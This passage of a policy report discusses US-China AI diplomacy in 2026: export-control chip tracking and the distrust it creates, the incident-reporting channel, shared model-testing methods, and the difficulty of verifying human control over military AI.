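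This plan is practical because export rules give chip makers a reason to build the features, but it also damages the trust that a treaty would need. Chinese officials cited American proposals for tracking chips when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. They would have good reason to distrust a neutral verification system that began as an American export condition, even if its code later became public. The June order, issued without consultation or published evidence, gave American allies a similar reason for doubt. Using location data to delay a friendly country's next chip licence would deepen that doubt.

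Supporters can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified treaties without trusting each other, although neither had to rely on the other's instruments alone. The equivalent for AI would be jointly designed devices, or equipment at the data centre's external network connection that each side could inspect. With either approach, a treaty would not depend on trusting Nvidia. American officials would have to accept matching checks on American chips, which no current US law or bill offers.

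### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The first session took place that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

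US and Chinese officials concentrated on warning each other about AI accidents. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, and the two sides explored a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described mistrust as a main obstacle. The leaders' meeting in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two sides committed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

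Before that dialogue, Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could help with verification later, because governments are unlikely to accept each other's scores if they have never compared their tests.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on remote access to chips took effect. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for human control of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the official September statements had promised only talks and a channel for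 incidents. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the improvement in relations.

Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on AI development or offered to let the other check its chips. Without a limit there is nothing for inspectors to verify, so the incident channel is a modest start. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but did not agree to station inspectors at each other's missile plants until 1987.

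The clearest commitment from Shenzhen would be among the hardest to verify. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Petrie and colleagues consider putting a guarantee processor in a weapon such as a drone, where it could certify the limits programmed into the weapon. But they say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swapped the chip once a conflict began.
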